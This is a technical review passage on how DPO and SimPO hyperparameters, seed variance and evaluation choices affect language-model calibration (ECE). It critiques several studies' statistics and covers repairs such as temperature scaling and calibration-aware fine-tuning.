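Xie et al. and Huang et al. both ran DPO with a beta of 0.05, but they used different models, data and learning rates, so we can learn little about any single setting from comparing their results. A better test changes one setting and holds the others fixed, as Huang et al. did when they measured ECE at different values of DPO's beta. Most studies of other settings measured only accuracy, reward scores or win rates.

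### The two effects of beta

Beta appears twice in the derivative of the DPO loss, $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)$, where $D$ is the log-probability the chosen response has gained on the rejected one. The beta in front scales the derivative for every pair, and the beta inside $\sigma$ determines how quickly the derivative shrinks as $D$ grows. At the start of training, the derivative is four times as large with a beta of 0.2 as with a beta of 0.05. Once $D$ reaches 20 nats, it is only about a quarter as large with the higher beta, because the $\sigma$ factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, compared with 0.27 for the lower beta.

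This is why papers give conflicting descriptions of a higher beta. Huang and colleagues follow the original derivation, in which a higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference model. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a higher beta as a stronger preference signal that can make updates too aggressive.

Kruzhilov shows that both can be right. At a fixed learning rate, a very small beta barely moves the model because the gradients are tiny. As beta rises, the model drifts further from the reference model until beta reaches about 4.6 times $\tau$, the tolerance at which training effectively stops. Above that, the drift shrinks again. He estimates $\tau$ at 0.0006, which puts the peak at a beta of about 0.003, well below the usual values. By the same formula, the chosen response gains about 88 nats at a beta of 0.05,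 51 at 0.1 and 29 at 0.2. His estimate of $\tau$ comes from plain gradient descent on a small model, so the exact numbers won't apply to runs with Adam, but in the usual range a lower beta should mean more drift.

### ECE at three values of beta

Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct at these three betas, with the same 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs and one epoch each. The first row shows the model before this training, and implied mean confidence is again accuracy plus ECE.

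| Beta | ECE | Accuracy | Implied mean confidence | First-token logit margin | Confident errors (0.95 or above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.357 | 47.8% | 83.5% | 3.61 | 1,615 |
| 0.20 | 0.370 | 47.4% | 84.4% | 3.79 | 1,595 |
| 0.10 | 0.377 | 47.2% | 84.9% | 3.90 | 1,630 |
| 0.05 | 0.389 | 46.8% | 85.7% | 4.07 | 1,701 |

Every measure gets worse as beta falls. At all three betas, higher confidence accounts for about 70% of the rise in ECE, and lower accuracy accounts for the rest. A lower beta therefore seems to take the model further in the same direction, as Kruzhilov's analysis suggests. At a beta of 0.20, the model made slightly fewer confident errors than before DPO, even though its ECE was higher.

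Halving beta raised ECE slightly each time, by 0.007 and then by 0.012. Both increases are larger than the 0.0006 difference between the paper's two listings for a beta of 0.10. The sweep has only one figure per beta, on one model, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The capped loss, BDM-DPO, gave an ECE of 0.362 at every beta. Its cap applies to beta times $D$, so the chosen response can gain four times as many nats before reaching the cap at a beta of 0.05 as at 0.20. If most pairs reached the cap, the number of nats gained on the training pairs can't by itself determine ECE.

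### Chat benchmarks favour a low beta

Developers usually choose beta by the quality of chat responses, which can favour the values that gave the worst calibration in this sweep. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses, *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports length-corrected win rates for DPO of 19.2% at a beta of 0.01, 10.4% at 0.05, 8.7% at 0.10 and 6.6% at 0.80.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On their main dataset, the lowest beta they tried, 0.01, gave the best combined score at every size. Huang and colleagues report ECE only for betas of 0.05 or higher, so we don't know how much such a low beta worsens calibration.

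A low beta can also damage a model's outputs. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B trained on one kind of preference data at a beta of 0.05 ended its responses by counting upwards or repeating itself. The researchers raised beta to 0.2 for that run. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, at least 20 times the rates Meng and colleagues used for preference training, so the learning rate may also have contributed.

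The choice of beta matters less on some tasks. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* trained on pairs of a correct and an incorrect label for paraphrase detection. Its best beta was 0.2, but accuracy differed only modestly between beta values.

### Abrupt changes in "The Viscosity of Logic"

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) argues that a model's abilities can change abruptly with beta. He trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 betas from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh base model and trained adapters instead of the full model, using 200 updates on batches of four and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

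He tested the models with 14 probes: three for logic, three for arithmetic, four for output format, two for sycophancy (agreeing with false claims) and two for negation. The score on a probe is the correct answer's average log-probability per token minus an incorrect answer's, so a positive score means the model gave the correct answer the higher average.

Mistral's average logic score was positive only at betas of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and negative at the other ten. Pollanen calls this range a logic-positive pocket and compares its edges to a phase transition, but the scores on the three individual problems don't support that description. One syllogism had a positive score at every beta, the other only at 0.001, which is outside the pocket, and the ordering problem at none. Inside the pocket, the model therefore preferred the correct answer on one of the three problems, the same number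 as at every other beta except 0.001. At 0.001 it preferred the correct answer on two, but its average score was the lowest in the sweep.

The changes in the average are also close in size to the random variation between runs. The score fell from +0.16 at a beta of 0.008 to −0.06 at 0.009. Five seeds at a beta of 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds would typically differ by almost as much as that drop. Pollanen warns that scores near the pocket can change sign with the seed, and most of the sweep used only one seed. LLaMA's variance on logic was about a twenty-seventh of Mistral's.

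Pollanen's other main finding is that the preference margin can be negatively correlated with ability. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the final preference margin and the logic score was −0.91 over the 13 betas. All 13 runs differ in beta, so any two quantities that trend with beta will correlate strongly. The correlation also doesn't show that LLaMA lost much ability, because Pollanen describes its logic profile as flat. For Mistral, the correlation was +0.27 on logic and −0.70 on format. These results are good reasons not to choose a model by its preference margin alone, but they don't establish that a larger margin damages reasoning.

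Pollanen also contrasts the probes with GSM8K. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy peaked at a beta of 0.02, where Pollanen describes its logic scores as "strongly negative", but the results table gives a logic score of −0.02 at that beta, which is practically zero.

Pollanen also tested whether the order of the betas matters, using five seeds. Training Mistral at a beta of 0.01 for 200 steps gave an average logic score of +0.29. Training at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200 gave −0.12. He calls this hysteresis, meaning that lowering the beta did not undo the damage from the higher one. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032, while a rank test that makes weaker assumptions gave 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs. The second path also had twice as many updates, and without a run of 400 steps at 0.01 for comparison, the extra training could explain the whole difference.

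None of this measures calibration, because the probes only compare two fixed answers.

### Drift from the starting model and a bound on ECE

If a lower beta harms calibration by letting the model drift, there should be a relation between drift and ECE. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, proposed one before most of the work described here. Their theorem covers a family of divergence measures. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with $\theta_1$ as the trained model and $\theta_2$ as the starting one, it states that

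$$\text{ECE}(\theta_1)-\text{ECE}(\theta_2)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[2\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_1}(\cdot\mid x),\pi_{\theta_2}(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\Big]$$

where the average is over prompts and each model samples its answers. A well-calibrated model that has barely moved should therefore still be well calibrated.

The inequality doesn't hold for every pair of models. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each on every question and samples its answer. It is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. Training then raises the probability of the wrong option to 51% on every question. Answers given with 51% confidence are now always wrong and those given with 49% confidence are always right, so ECE is 0.51. The KL divergence is only 0.0002 nats, for which the theorem's limit on the rise in ECE is 0.04. ECE jumps because right and wrong answers no longer share one confidence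 level.

The bound does hold if the trained model is overconfident at every confidence level. ECE then equals mean confidence minus accuracy, and a small change in the probabilities can change each of these only slightly. But the bound is very loose, reaching 1, the highest possible ECE, at a divergence of 0.125 nats. To guarantee that ECE rises by no more than 0.02, roughly the effect of one epoch in Huang and colleagues' runs, the divergence must be below 0.00005 nats. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so a model can drift a long way and become better calibrated.

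Wang and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue preferences at betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, using DPO and variants based on other divergences. ECE rose during training, but less at higher betas. The direction matches the later sweep, although their ECE measures calibration on preferences rather than facts. They treated each pair as a two-way choice and tested whether the model's confidence in one response matched how often annotators had chosen it.

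### Learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and so how far the model moves in a given number of steps. It doesn't appear in the loss. Mahadik and colleagues varied the learning rate and beta together and compared the resulting models by Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons. Another language model judged the comparisons.

At four billion parameters, the best and worst combinations of settings were about 295 Elo points apart, equivalent to the best model winning 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The best DPO model scored 176 points above the SFT model it started from, so the worst scored roughly 120 points below it. A comparison of DPO with another method can therefore favor either one, depending on which method the settings suit.

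The best learning rate also depended on the test. For the four-billion-parameter model, it was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on chat benchmarks and 2 × 10⁻⁶ on a group of seven fixed benchmarks, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Rankings of the settings showed little agreement across those seven benchmarks. The setting with the best chat score, or the best accuracy on one task, may not have the lowest ECE.

Validation loss was no better as a guide. The run with the lowest loss was the worst chat model at 0.6 billion parameters and was not close to optimal at any size. The best settings also changed with the data. When Mahadik and colleagues replaced their preference data with UltraFeedback but kept the same SFT models, the best setting became the worst of nine at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each setting with one seed, so some reversals may be noise.

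*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tuned SimPO's learning rate with beta and the target margin fixed. The best value was 8 × 10⁻⁶ for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10⁻⁶ for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Meng and colleagues, who rely on a small learning rate to keep SimPO stable, went no higher than 10⁻⁶. In one of their later Llama models, halving the rate prevented most of the loss in maths accuracy. This is the clearest evidence that the learning rate affects accuracy after SimPO. ECE is not reported for any of these sweeps.

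### SimPO's beta and target margin

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) used about 86,000 GPU hours to compare DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO over a wide range of settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on safety preferences and tested it on a different set of dialogues, with a reward model as the judge.

At their best settings, the three methods performed similarly. SimPO's average reward was 2.7% higher than DPO's, and length-normalised DPO's was 0.3% higher. DPO got worse more quickly as its settings moved away from the best ones, so Ahrabian and colleagues recommend SimPO as a starting point. SimPO's advantage may come partly from how the settings were searched. DPO's betas ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ranged from 1.0 to 2.5, a factor of only 2.5. SimPO was also tested with 24 combinations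 of beta and gamma, compared with five betas for DPO, which gave it more chances to reach a high score. The researchers say they widened each range until the results levelled off or became extremely variable, but this only partly makes up for the unequal searches.

For DPO, a lower beta gave higher rewards on average but more variable results, and the researchers considered 0.05 the best compromise. For SimPO, the best runs had a gamma between 1.0 and 1.4, which matches the advice of Meng and colleagues. The researchers recommend a gamma of about 1.2 with a beta of 1.0 or 1.5. The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) lists a higher beta for SimPO, 2.0 or 2.5.

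Lowering SimPO's beta at a fixed gamma raises the required lead, $\gamma/\beta$. At the recommended settings, the chosen response's geometric-mean probability must be 2.2 to 3.3 times the rejected one's before the expression inside $\sigma$ reaches zero, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 times in Meng and colleagues' main experiments. They suspected that requiring a larger lead harms calibration, so tuning for reward could make confidence less reliable here too, but Ahrabian and colleagues measured neither ECE nor accuracy.

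The best DPO model had a measured KL divergence of 55 from its SFT starting point, and the best SimPO model had about 44. SimPO can therefore stay closer to its starting point than DPO even without a reference model. Both values are hundreds of times larger than the value at which Wang and colleagues' bound becomes useless.

### Number of epochs

Beta and the number of epochs are the only training settings with ECE figures at several values. In Huang and colleagues' ten-epoch run, ECE rose and accuracy fell, though the first row of the table reporting these results is doubtful. The counts of confident errors at intermediate epochs are also uncertain. After three epochs, one table lists 1,890, while the percentage in another implies about 2,046. The two tables agree again at epochs eight and ten.

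Accuracy fell much less on exam questions than on the factual questions. Over the ten epochs, MMLU accuracy fell from 62.7% to 61.8%, while accuracy on the factual questions fell by nearly five points. The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge scores were each identical to two decimal places before and after training, which would be a surprising coincidence after so many epochs.

The effect of more epochs also depends on the learning rate. Many training runs lower it gradually to zero, so a model saved after one epoch of a ten-epoch run has had a higher average learning rate than a model from a complete one-epoch run. Li and colleagues found in *ECHO* that a longer training budget can make a stable SimPO run collapse, so both the learning rate and the number of epochs are important to report.

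### SFT or instruction-tuned starting models

A starting model that has already had preference training may respond differently from one that has had only SFT. Huang and colleagues applied one epoch of DPO to both kinds.

| Starting model | Accuracy after DPO | ECE after DPO | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with SFT | 45.2% | 0.224 | 1,180 | 12.7% |
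| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.6% | 0.282 | 1,630 | 15.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B with SFT | 48.2% | 0.142 | 102 | 1.1% |

For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, 3.2% of confident answers were wrong. In both families, the models that started from SFT alone were therefore more reliable at high confidence after DPO. But this doesn't show that DPO does more damage to an instruction-tuned model, because the comparison has no ECE from before DPO and the difference could already have existed.

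The figures are also uncertain. The Mistral-7B-Instruct row repeats the doubtful first row of the ten-epoch table. If the trained model's ECE was about 0.377, as other tables suggest, the gap between the two Mistral starting models is 0.15, not 0.06. The 1,180 confident errors for the SFT starting model match the untrained Instruct model's count on PopQA alone. The 102 errors for LLaMA-3-8B appear in another table under a Llama-3.1 model with an accuracy of 54.2%.

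The best evidence that the starting model matters comes from outcomes other than ECE. In *ECHO*, SimPO training collapsed when it started from either of two base models, but not when it started from an SFT model. Similar preference data lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's maths accuracy but slightly raised Gemma's. Saeidi and colleagues compared models trained with SFT first, without SFT, and from an instruction-tuned model, but their 13 benchmarks measure task performance rather than calibration.

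### Adapters or full training

Adapters might protect calibration because they restrict how the model can change. In *ECHO*, a long SimPO run with adapters on a Llama-2 base model produced far fewer degenerate samples than a run that trained every parameter. None of these studies compared ECE after adapter training and full-parameter training with the other settings fixed.

Whether a run used adapters also matters for interpreting its learning rate. Pollanen's rate for adapters was 50 to 167 times the rates that Meng and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues report a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ without specifying whether they used adapters. That rate would be high compared with Meng and colleagues' rates and low compared with Pollanen's, so it is hard to judge whether it was high or low for their DPO runs.

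### Direction and strength of each effect

The last column rates the evidence for an effect on the calibration of answers, not on the quantity that the study measured.

| Setting | Result | What the study measured | Evidence for an effect on ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO beta, 0.20 to 0.05 (Huang and colleagues) | ECE up by 0.019, accuracy down by 0.6 points | ECE and accuracy | Moderate: other settings fixed, but one model and one figure per beta |
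| DPO beta, 0.9 to 0.1 (Wang and colleagues) | Larger rise in ECE | ECE for preferences only | Weak and indirect |
| DPO beta, 0.80 to 0.01 (*LSC-DPO*) | Win rate up from 6.6% to 19.2% | Win rate only | None |
| DPO beta, 13 values (Pollanen) | Irregular changes in logic scores | Log-probability differences on probes | None |
| Learning rate and beta together (Mahadik and colleagues) | Up to 295 Elo points between settings | Chat and benchmark scores only | None |
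| SimPO's gamma (Ahrabian and colleagues) | Best between 1.0 and 1.4 | Reward and drift only | None |
| More epochs of DPO (Huang and colleagues) | ECE up, accuracy down | ECE and accuracy | Moderate for the direction, weak for the size |
| Instruction-tuned start instead of SFT (Huang and colleagues) | Higher ECE after DPO | ECE and accuracy after DPO only | Weak: no ECE before DPO |
| Adapters instead of full training (Li and colleagues) | Fewer degenerate samples with SimPO | Text quality only | None |

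## Differences between seeds, and how many runs are needed

Huang and colleagues report one ECE for each value of beta, so their sweep can't show how much ECE varies when only the seed changes. A rise of 0.02 after DPO is solid evidence if repeated runs typically differ by 0.001, but it could be luck if they typically differ by 0.02.

### What a seed changes

The seed determines the order of the training pairs, and so which pairs share an update and which come last. If training uses dropout, the seed also determines which parts of the network are randomly switched off at each step. If training adds new adapters, the seed sets the adapters' random starting weights.

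Runs that differ only in their seed use the same starting model, loss, training settings and test questions, and the same preference pairs if those come from an existing dataset. Five seeds therefore show how well a result repeats for one model and one dataset, but not whether it holds for others.

In some set-ups, the seed affects few parts of training. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started all its preference runs from the same fine-tuned adapter, so the seed did not affect the adapter's starting weights. If researchers train all of a model's parameters without dropout, the seed may change only the order of the data.

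### Which calibration results come from repeated training

Among the main calibration studies, only Parikh and colleagues averaged ECE over several training runs, using five seeds. Huang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Abas and colleagues each report one figure per model with no spread. Xiao, Hou and colleagues measured four released models, each from a single training history. Every figure for SimPO's effect on ECE therefore lacks a spread over seeds.

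Researchers can report error bars without repeating the training. Suppose they train one model and measure its ECE on five random halves of the test set. The five values differ because the questions differ, but an unusual training run would affect all five.

Studies of released models have the same limit. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair for poor calibration on the same four models as Xiao, Hou and colleagues. Repeating the repair with new seeds could show how much its results vary, but not how much the results of the original preference training vary, because each model went through that training only once. Both groups also chose the models partly for their poor calibration, which is a little like training with many seeds and keeping the worst results.

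### The spread over five seeds in oxRL

The largest set of repeated runs is Li's comparison of 20 preference losses with the oxRL software, which measured accuracy on GSM8K, not ECE.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 points |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 points |
| BetaDPO, which adapts beta during training | 45.8% | 4.3 points |
| AlphaPO, which has no reference model | 41.7% | 5.1 points |
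| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 points |

With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, two DPO runs would differ by about 2.6 points on average. If a model is overconfident in every bin and its mean confidence stays the same, each point of accuracy it loses adds 0.01 to ECE. A similar spread in accuracy on factual questions would therefore give ECE a standard deviation of about 0.023, slightly more than the rise that Huang and colleagues found after one epoch of DPO. Nobody has measured this directly, and the spread could be much smaller on questions that the preference data don't cover.

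### Runs that ignored their seeds

Li later found a fault that makes many of these standard deviations hard to trust. The oxRL software used DistributedSampler, a PyTorch component that shuffles the data and divides it among several processes. The processes must all use the same shuffled order to avoid training on the same examples, so the sampler's seed defaults to 0. Li's code never passed the sampler each run's own seed, so every run saw the data in the same order. With the same starting weights and no other source of randomness, many runs with different seeds were exact copies.

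In the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. The published spread for both DPO and SimPO at 7 billion parameters is also zero. Li trained adapters at that size, and the seed normally changes an adapter's starting weights, so the zero suggests that the seed didn't affect the adapters either. If so, the researcher counted one run several times, and the zero spread isn't evidence of stability.

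In the comparison of 20 methods, twelve had final training losses that were identical to the last digit across all five seeds, so the five models trained with each of these methods were almost certainly identical too. The evaluation always picked the most likely next token, so identical models should have given nearly identical answers. Yet accuracy varied between seeds for all 20 methods. Even if the other eight had the largest spreads, at least one of the twelve had a standard deviation of at least 2.4 points. Some of the published error bars may therefore reflect something other than the seed. Li doesn't explain the discrepancy or list the twelve methods.

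Copies also distort significance tests. If a researcher counts five copies of a run as five independent runs, the standard error comes out too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

After fixing the code, Li repeated several methods with three seeds each. All three DPO runs and all three SimPO runs scored below the earlier result for their method.

| Method | Faulty runs | Corrected runs | Corrected mean |
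|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.6%, 49.4%, 48.2% | 49.1% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 36.9%, 38.1%, 41.1% | 38.7% |

With one corrected run of each method, the gap between them could have been anywhere from 7.1 to 12.7 points.

### Whether the gap between DPO and SimPO could be chance

In the five-seed comparison, SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.27^2}{5}+\frac{2.12^2}{5}} \approx 1.39$$

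so the gap is about eight standard errors. This calculation assumes five independent runs of each method, which the sampler fault puts in doubt. But the corrected runs give nearly the same result, with a gap of 10.4 points and a standard error of 1.33. Seeds alone can't plausibly explain a gap this large, although the low beta that Li used for SimPO may.

The same data are much weaker evidence that other methods are no better than DPO. ORPO's average was 4.1 points higher than DPO's, but the difference wasn't significant after Bonferroni correction. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the difference would have to be about 4.6 points at the usual 5% threshold and nearly 8 points at the corrected one. Detecting a 1-point difference at the usual threshold would take about 80 runs of each method.

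A few runs also give a poor estimate of how much scores vary. Li concludes that DPO is less stable at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, because two runs at the larger size scored 16.5% and 12.4%. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from two runs is 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With five runs, it is still 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

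### Two studies with stable results

In other work, the benefit of preference training was consistent across seeds. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal state. They asked questions about the reconstruction and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Over five seeds, DPO raised the score for the gist of the text by 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the score for details by 0.070, with a standard deviation of 0.009. These gains are about 20 and 17 times their standard errors.

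Zhao and colleagues calculated each gain by comparing the DPO model with the SFT model from the same seed. This pairing removes variation that the two models share. A calibration study could do the same if it repeated both SFT and DPO with each seed.

These gains show that DPO can repeatedly improve the quality it trains for, but they don't measure calibration. In the main experiment with the same set-up, the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 0.8% to 4.6%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how that share varied across the five seeds.

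Lin and colleagues trained a model to look at images from inside a simulated physics experiment and work out which controls someone had used. Two SimPO runs both scored 57.2%, or 675 correct answers out of 1,180, but they produced different models, which scored 57.0% and 55.0% on questions with four events. Two runs of KTO, a related method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on the four-event questions.

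The equal SimPO scores are encouraging but don't establish that SimPO is stable. Even if the true standard deviation between SimPO runs were 1 point, two runs would score within 0.1 points of each other about 6% of the time. Lin and colleagues list separate runs only for SimPO and KTO, so it is unclear whether SimPO's lead of 0.7 points over DPO would repeat.

### How many runs would detect a collapse

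An average over runs can hide a rare, severe failure. Suppose ECE rises by 0.02 in all five runs of one method, while with another method it stays the same in four runs and rises by 0.10 in the fifth. The average rise is 0.02 for both methods.

If a share $p$ of runs collapse and the runs are independent, the probability that none of $n$ runs collapses is $(1-p)^n$. If one run in five collapses, this probability is 0.8³ = 51% with three seeds and 0.8⁵ = 33% with five. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse requires 14 runs.

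| Runs | Chance of missing a collapse that affects 1 run in 5 | Chance of missing one that affects 1 run in 10 | Highest collapse rate compatible with no collapses (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 45% |
| 14 | 4% | 23% | 19% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |

Five clean runs are therefore compatible with a method that collapses almost half the time. The rates of 1 in 5 and 1 in 10 are only examples, since none of the calibration studies has enough runs to estimate a collapse rate. *ECHO* found 14 collapses among 17 model lineages, but it varied the model rather than the seed, so its results can't be used to estimate how often collapse occurs across seeds. The rate may also depend on settings such as beta, since Pollanen's logic scores could change sign with the seed near some beta values.

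### How many runs would detect a small rise

The number of runs needed to detect a small, consistent rise in ECE depends on how much ECE varies between runs. Huang and colleagues found a rise of 0.021 for DPO. One run is enough to detect a rise of that size only if the standard deviation over seeds is below about 0.01. Their DPO and SimPO models differed by 0.012, and detecting that difference with one run of each would require a standard deviation below about 0.004.

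If the spread between seeds were instead 0.02, similar to the accuracy spread in Li's five-seed comparison, about ten DPO runs would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.02 over a fixed starting model. Researchers would need about 45 runs each of DPO and SimPO to detect a difference of 0.012 between them. A few pilot runs can give a first estimate of the spread, which helps researchers judge whether to use three seeds or thirty.

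### Noise in ECE itself

More training runs don't correct errors in the way ECE measures calibration. ECE adds up absolute differences, so chance errors in different bins can't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 80% confidence, it may get seven or nine right, and both outcomes add to ECE. On average, a bin of $n_m$ answers from a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy $a$ has a measured gap of about

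$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_m}}$$

The table applies this to ten equally full bins, each with accuracy near 80%. The last column is for a model whose confidence is 2 percentage points too high in every bin, so its true ECE is 0.02.

| Test questions | Average measured ECE if true ECE is 0 | Average measured ECE if true ECE is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 187 | 0.074 | 0.076 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.048 |
| 2,000 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
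| 22,267 | 0.007 | 0.020 |

With 500 questions, a true rise in ECE from 0 to 0.02 would therefore appear as a rise of only 0.003. Averaging over more seeds doesn't fix this, because every run has the same upward bias on a test set of that size. The bias mostly disappears when the model is far too confident in every bin, because chance then rarely reverses the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. It matters little for Huang and colleagues' chat models, which had ECEs near 0.36 on more than 22,000 questions, but much more for a well calibrated model tested on a few hundred.

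Bin width also affects ECE. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 0.72 confidence and gets 62% of them right, and gives the other half with 0.78 confidence and gets 88% right. In a single bin from 0.7 to 0.8, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.75 leaves a gap of 0.10 in each half, so ECE is 0.10. Narrower bins reveal more of these gaps but hold fewer answers, which increases the upward bias.

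When bins have equal width, nearly all of a very confident model's answers can fall in the top bin. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this, but their boundaries move when training changes the model's confidence. Researchers should at least use the same questions and binning rule before and after training, and check whether the result holds with other numbers of bins.

They can also estimate the upward bias directly. They keep the model's confidences, replace each real outcome with a random one that is correct with the stated probability, and calculate ECE. The average over many repetitions is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences would get on a test set of that size.

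### What a calibration study should report

A study should list the result of every run, including failed ones, so that readers can tell whether a rise recurs across seeds or comes from one bad seed. It should also give a confidence interval for the mean. If results are roughly normal, the 95% interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean with five runs, and about 2.5 with three. This interval covers variation between runs on a fixed test set. To include uncertainty from the choice of questions, researchers can repeatedly resample both the runs and the questions.

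Accuracy and mean confidence belong beside ECE, so that readers don't have to infer one of them by assuming overconfidence in every bin.

The Brier score, a proper score, is a useful check on ECE. It needs no bins and has no upward bias on small test sets, because it averages one squared error per answer. But it also depends on the model's accuracy and on how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones, so it can't replace ECE and accuracy. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a Brier score of 0.09, while one that is right half the time and always 50% confident has a score of 0.25, although both are perfectly calibrated.

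Before comparing seeds, researchers should confirm that the seed changes training. They can print the first few batches of two runs, or compare the training losses after a few updates. If the losses match to the last digit, the two runs are probably copies.

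## Repairs, and what they reveal about the causes

A repair can also test what caused the problem. If dividing all of a model's logits by one number makes its confidence match its accuracy, the confidences were on the wrong scale. If accuracy is still low after that, training also changed which answers the model gives, and the repair has to change them back.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_i$ by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

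$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Researchers choose $T$ on questions with known answers and then keep it fixed.

Suppose a model gives options A to D the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. Temperature scaling with $T=2$ changes these to 58%, 21%, 13% and 8%, but the order is the same, so the model still answers A. If it answers 100 questions with these probabilities and gets 58 right, ECE falls from 0.25 to zero while accuracy stays at 58%. If it got 62 right before preference training, temperature scaling doesn't recover the four lost answers. Because the method can lower confidence to match the reduced accuracy, a low ECE afterwards doesn't show that the model has recovered.

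Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence in option letters to preference collapse. They fitted a temperature to each of their four released models. Average ECE fell from 0.174 to 0.080 on questions like those used for the fitting, and from 0.118 to 0.076 on ARC-Challenge, which the fitting data didn't include.

Jin and colleagues tested a bigger change of data by fitting the temperature on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, and applying it to multiple-choice exams. This raised ECE for Tülu 3 from 0.178 to 0.251 and for Vicuna from 0.058 to 0.095. It lowered ECE for the other two models, and the average stayed at 0.17. Fitting the temperature on the exam questions themselves reduced average ECE to 0.042. Rescaling a model's confidence can therefore remove most of the calibration error on one kind of question, but the right temperature differs between kinds of question.

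### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), the main repair that Xiao and colleagues propose, trains a finished model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Adding their calibration penalty made little difference, and the results they report are for ordinary SFT on the correct option letter, without the penalty. This reduced average ECE to 0.045 on questions similar to the training set and 0.042 on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points on the first set and 2 to 9 points on the second. Chat quality hardly suffered, as GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's responses to the original's in 52% of comparisons on average. These results fit Xie and colleagues' finding that SFT on correct answers calibrates a model much better than DPO does.

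A regularised version (RCFT) also trains on the text of the questions and adds the penalty. In each epoch, it sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, calculates the accuracy in each bin and pulls the model's top probability towards that accuracy. Average accuracy on similar questions rose from 58% to 78%, with an ECE of about 0.08. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was no higher on average than after plain CFT, so most of the 20-point gain seems specific to the benchmarks in the training data.

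The penalty isn't enough by itself. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on only the penalty, it moved towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%. Training the regularised version without the penalty reached 90% accuracy but left the model poorly calibrated.

Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off between accuracy and calibration with two regimes. Let $a^*$ be the highest accuracy a model can have with zero ECE. A model with lower accuracy is in the calibratable regime, where it can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A model with higher accuracy is in the non-calibratable regime, where by definition its ECE can't be zero. They place models fresh from DPO in the first regime and their RCFT models in the second. They leave open how to find $a^*$ for a real network.

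The second regime doesn't actually limit calibration, though. After RCFT, Tülu 3 was right on 83.4% of the questions similar to its training data. Replacing all its confidences with 0.834 would bring ECE to zero without changing any answers. Those confidences would be useless for finding errors, but the definition of $a^*$ allows them. The regimes are better read as describing what this kind of fine-tuning tends to reach.

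### When the same repair gives different results

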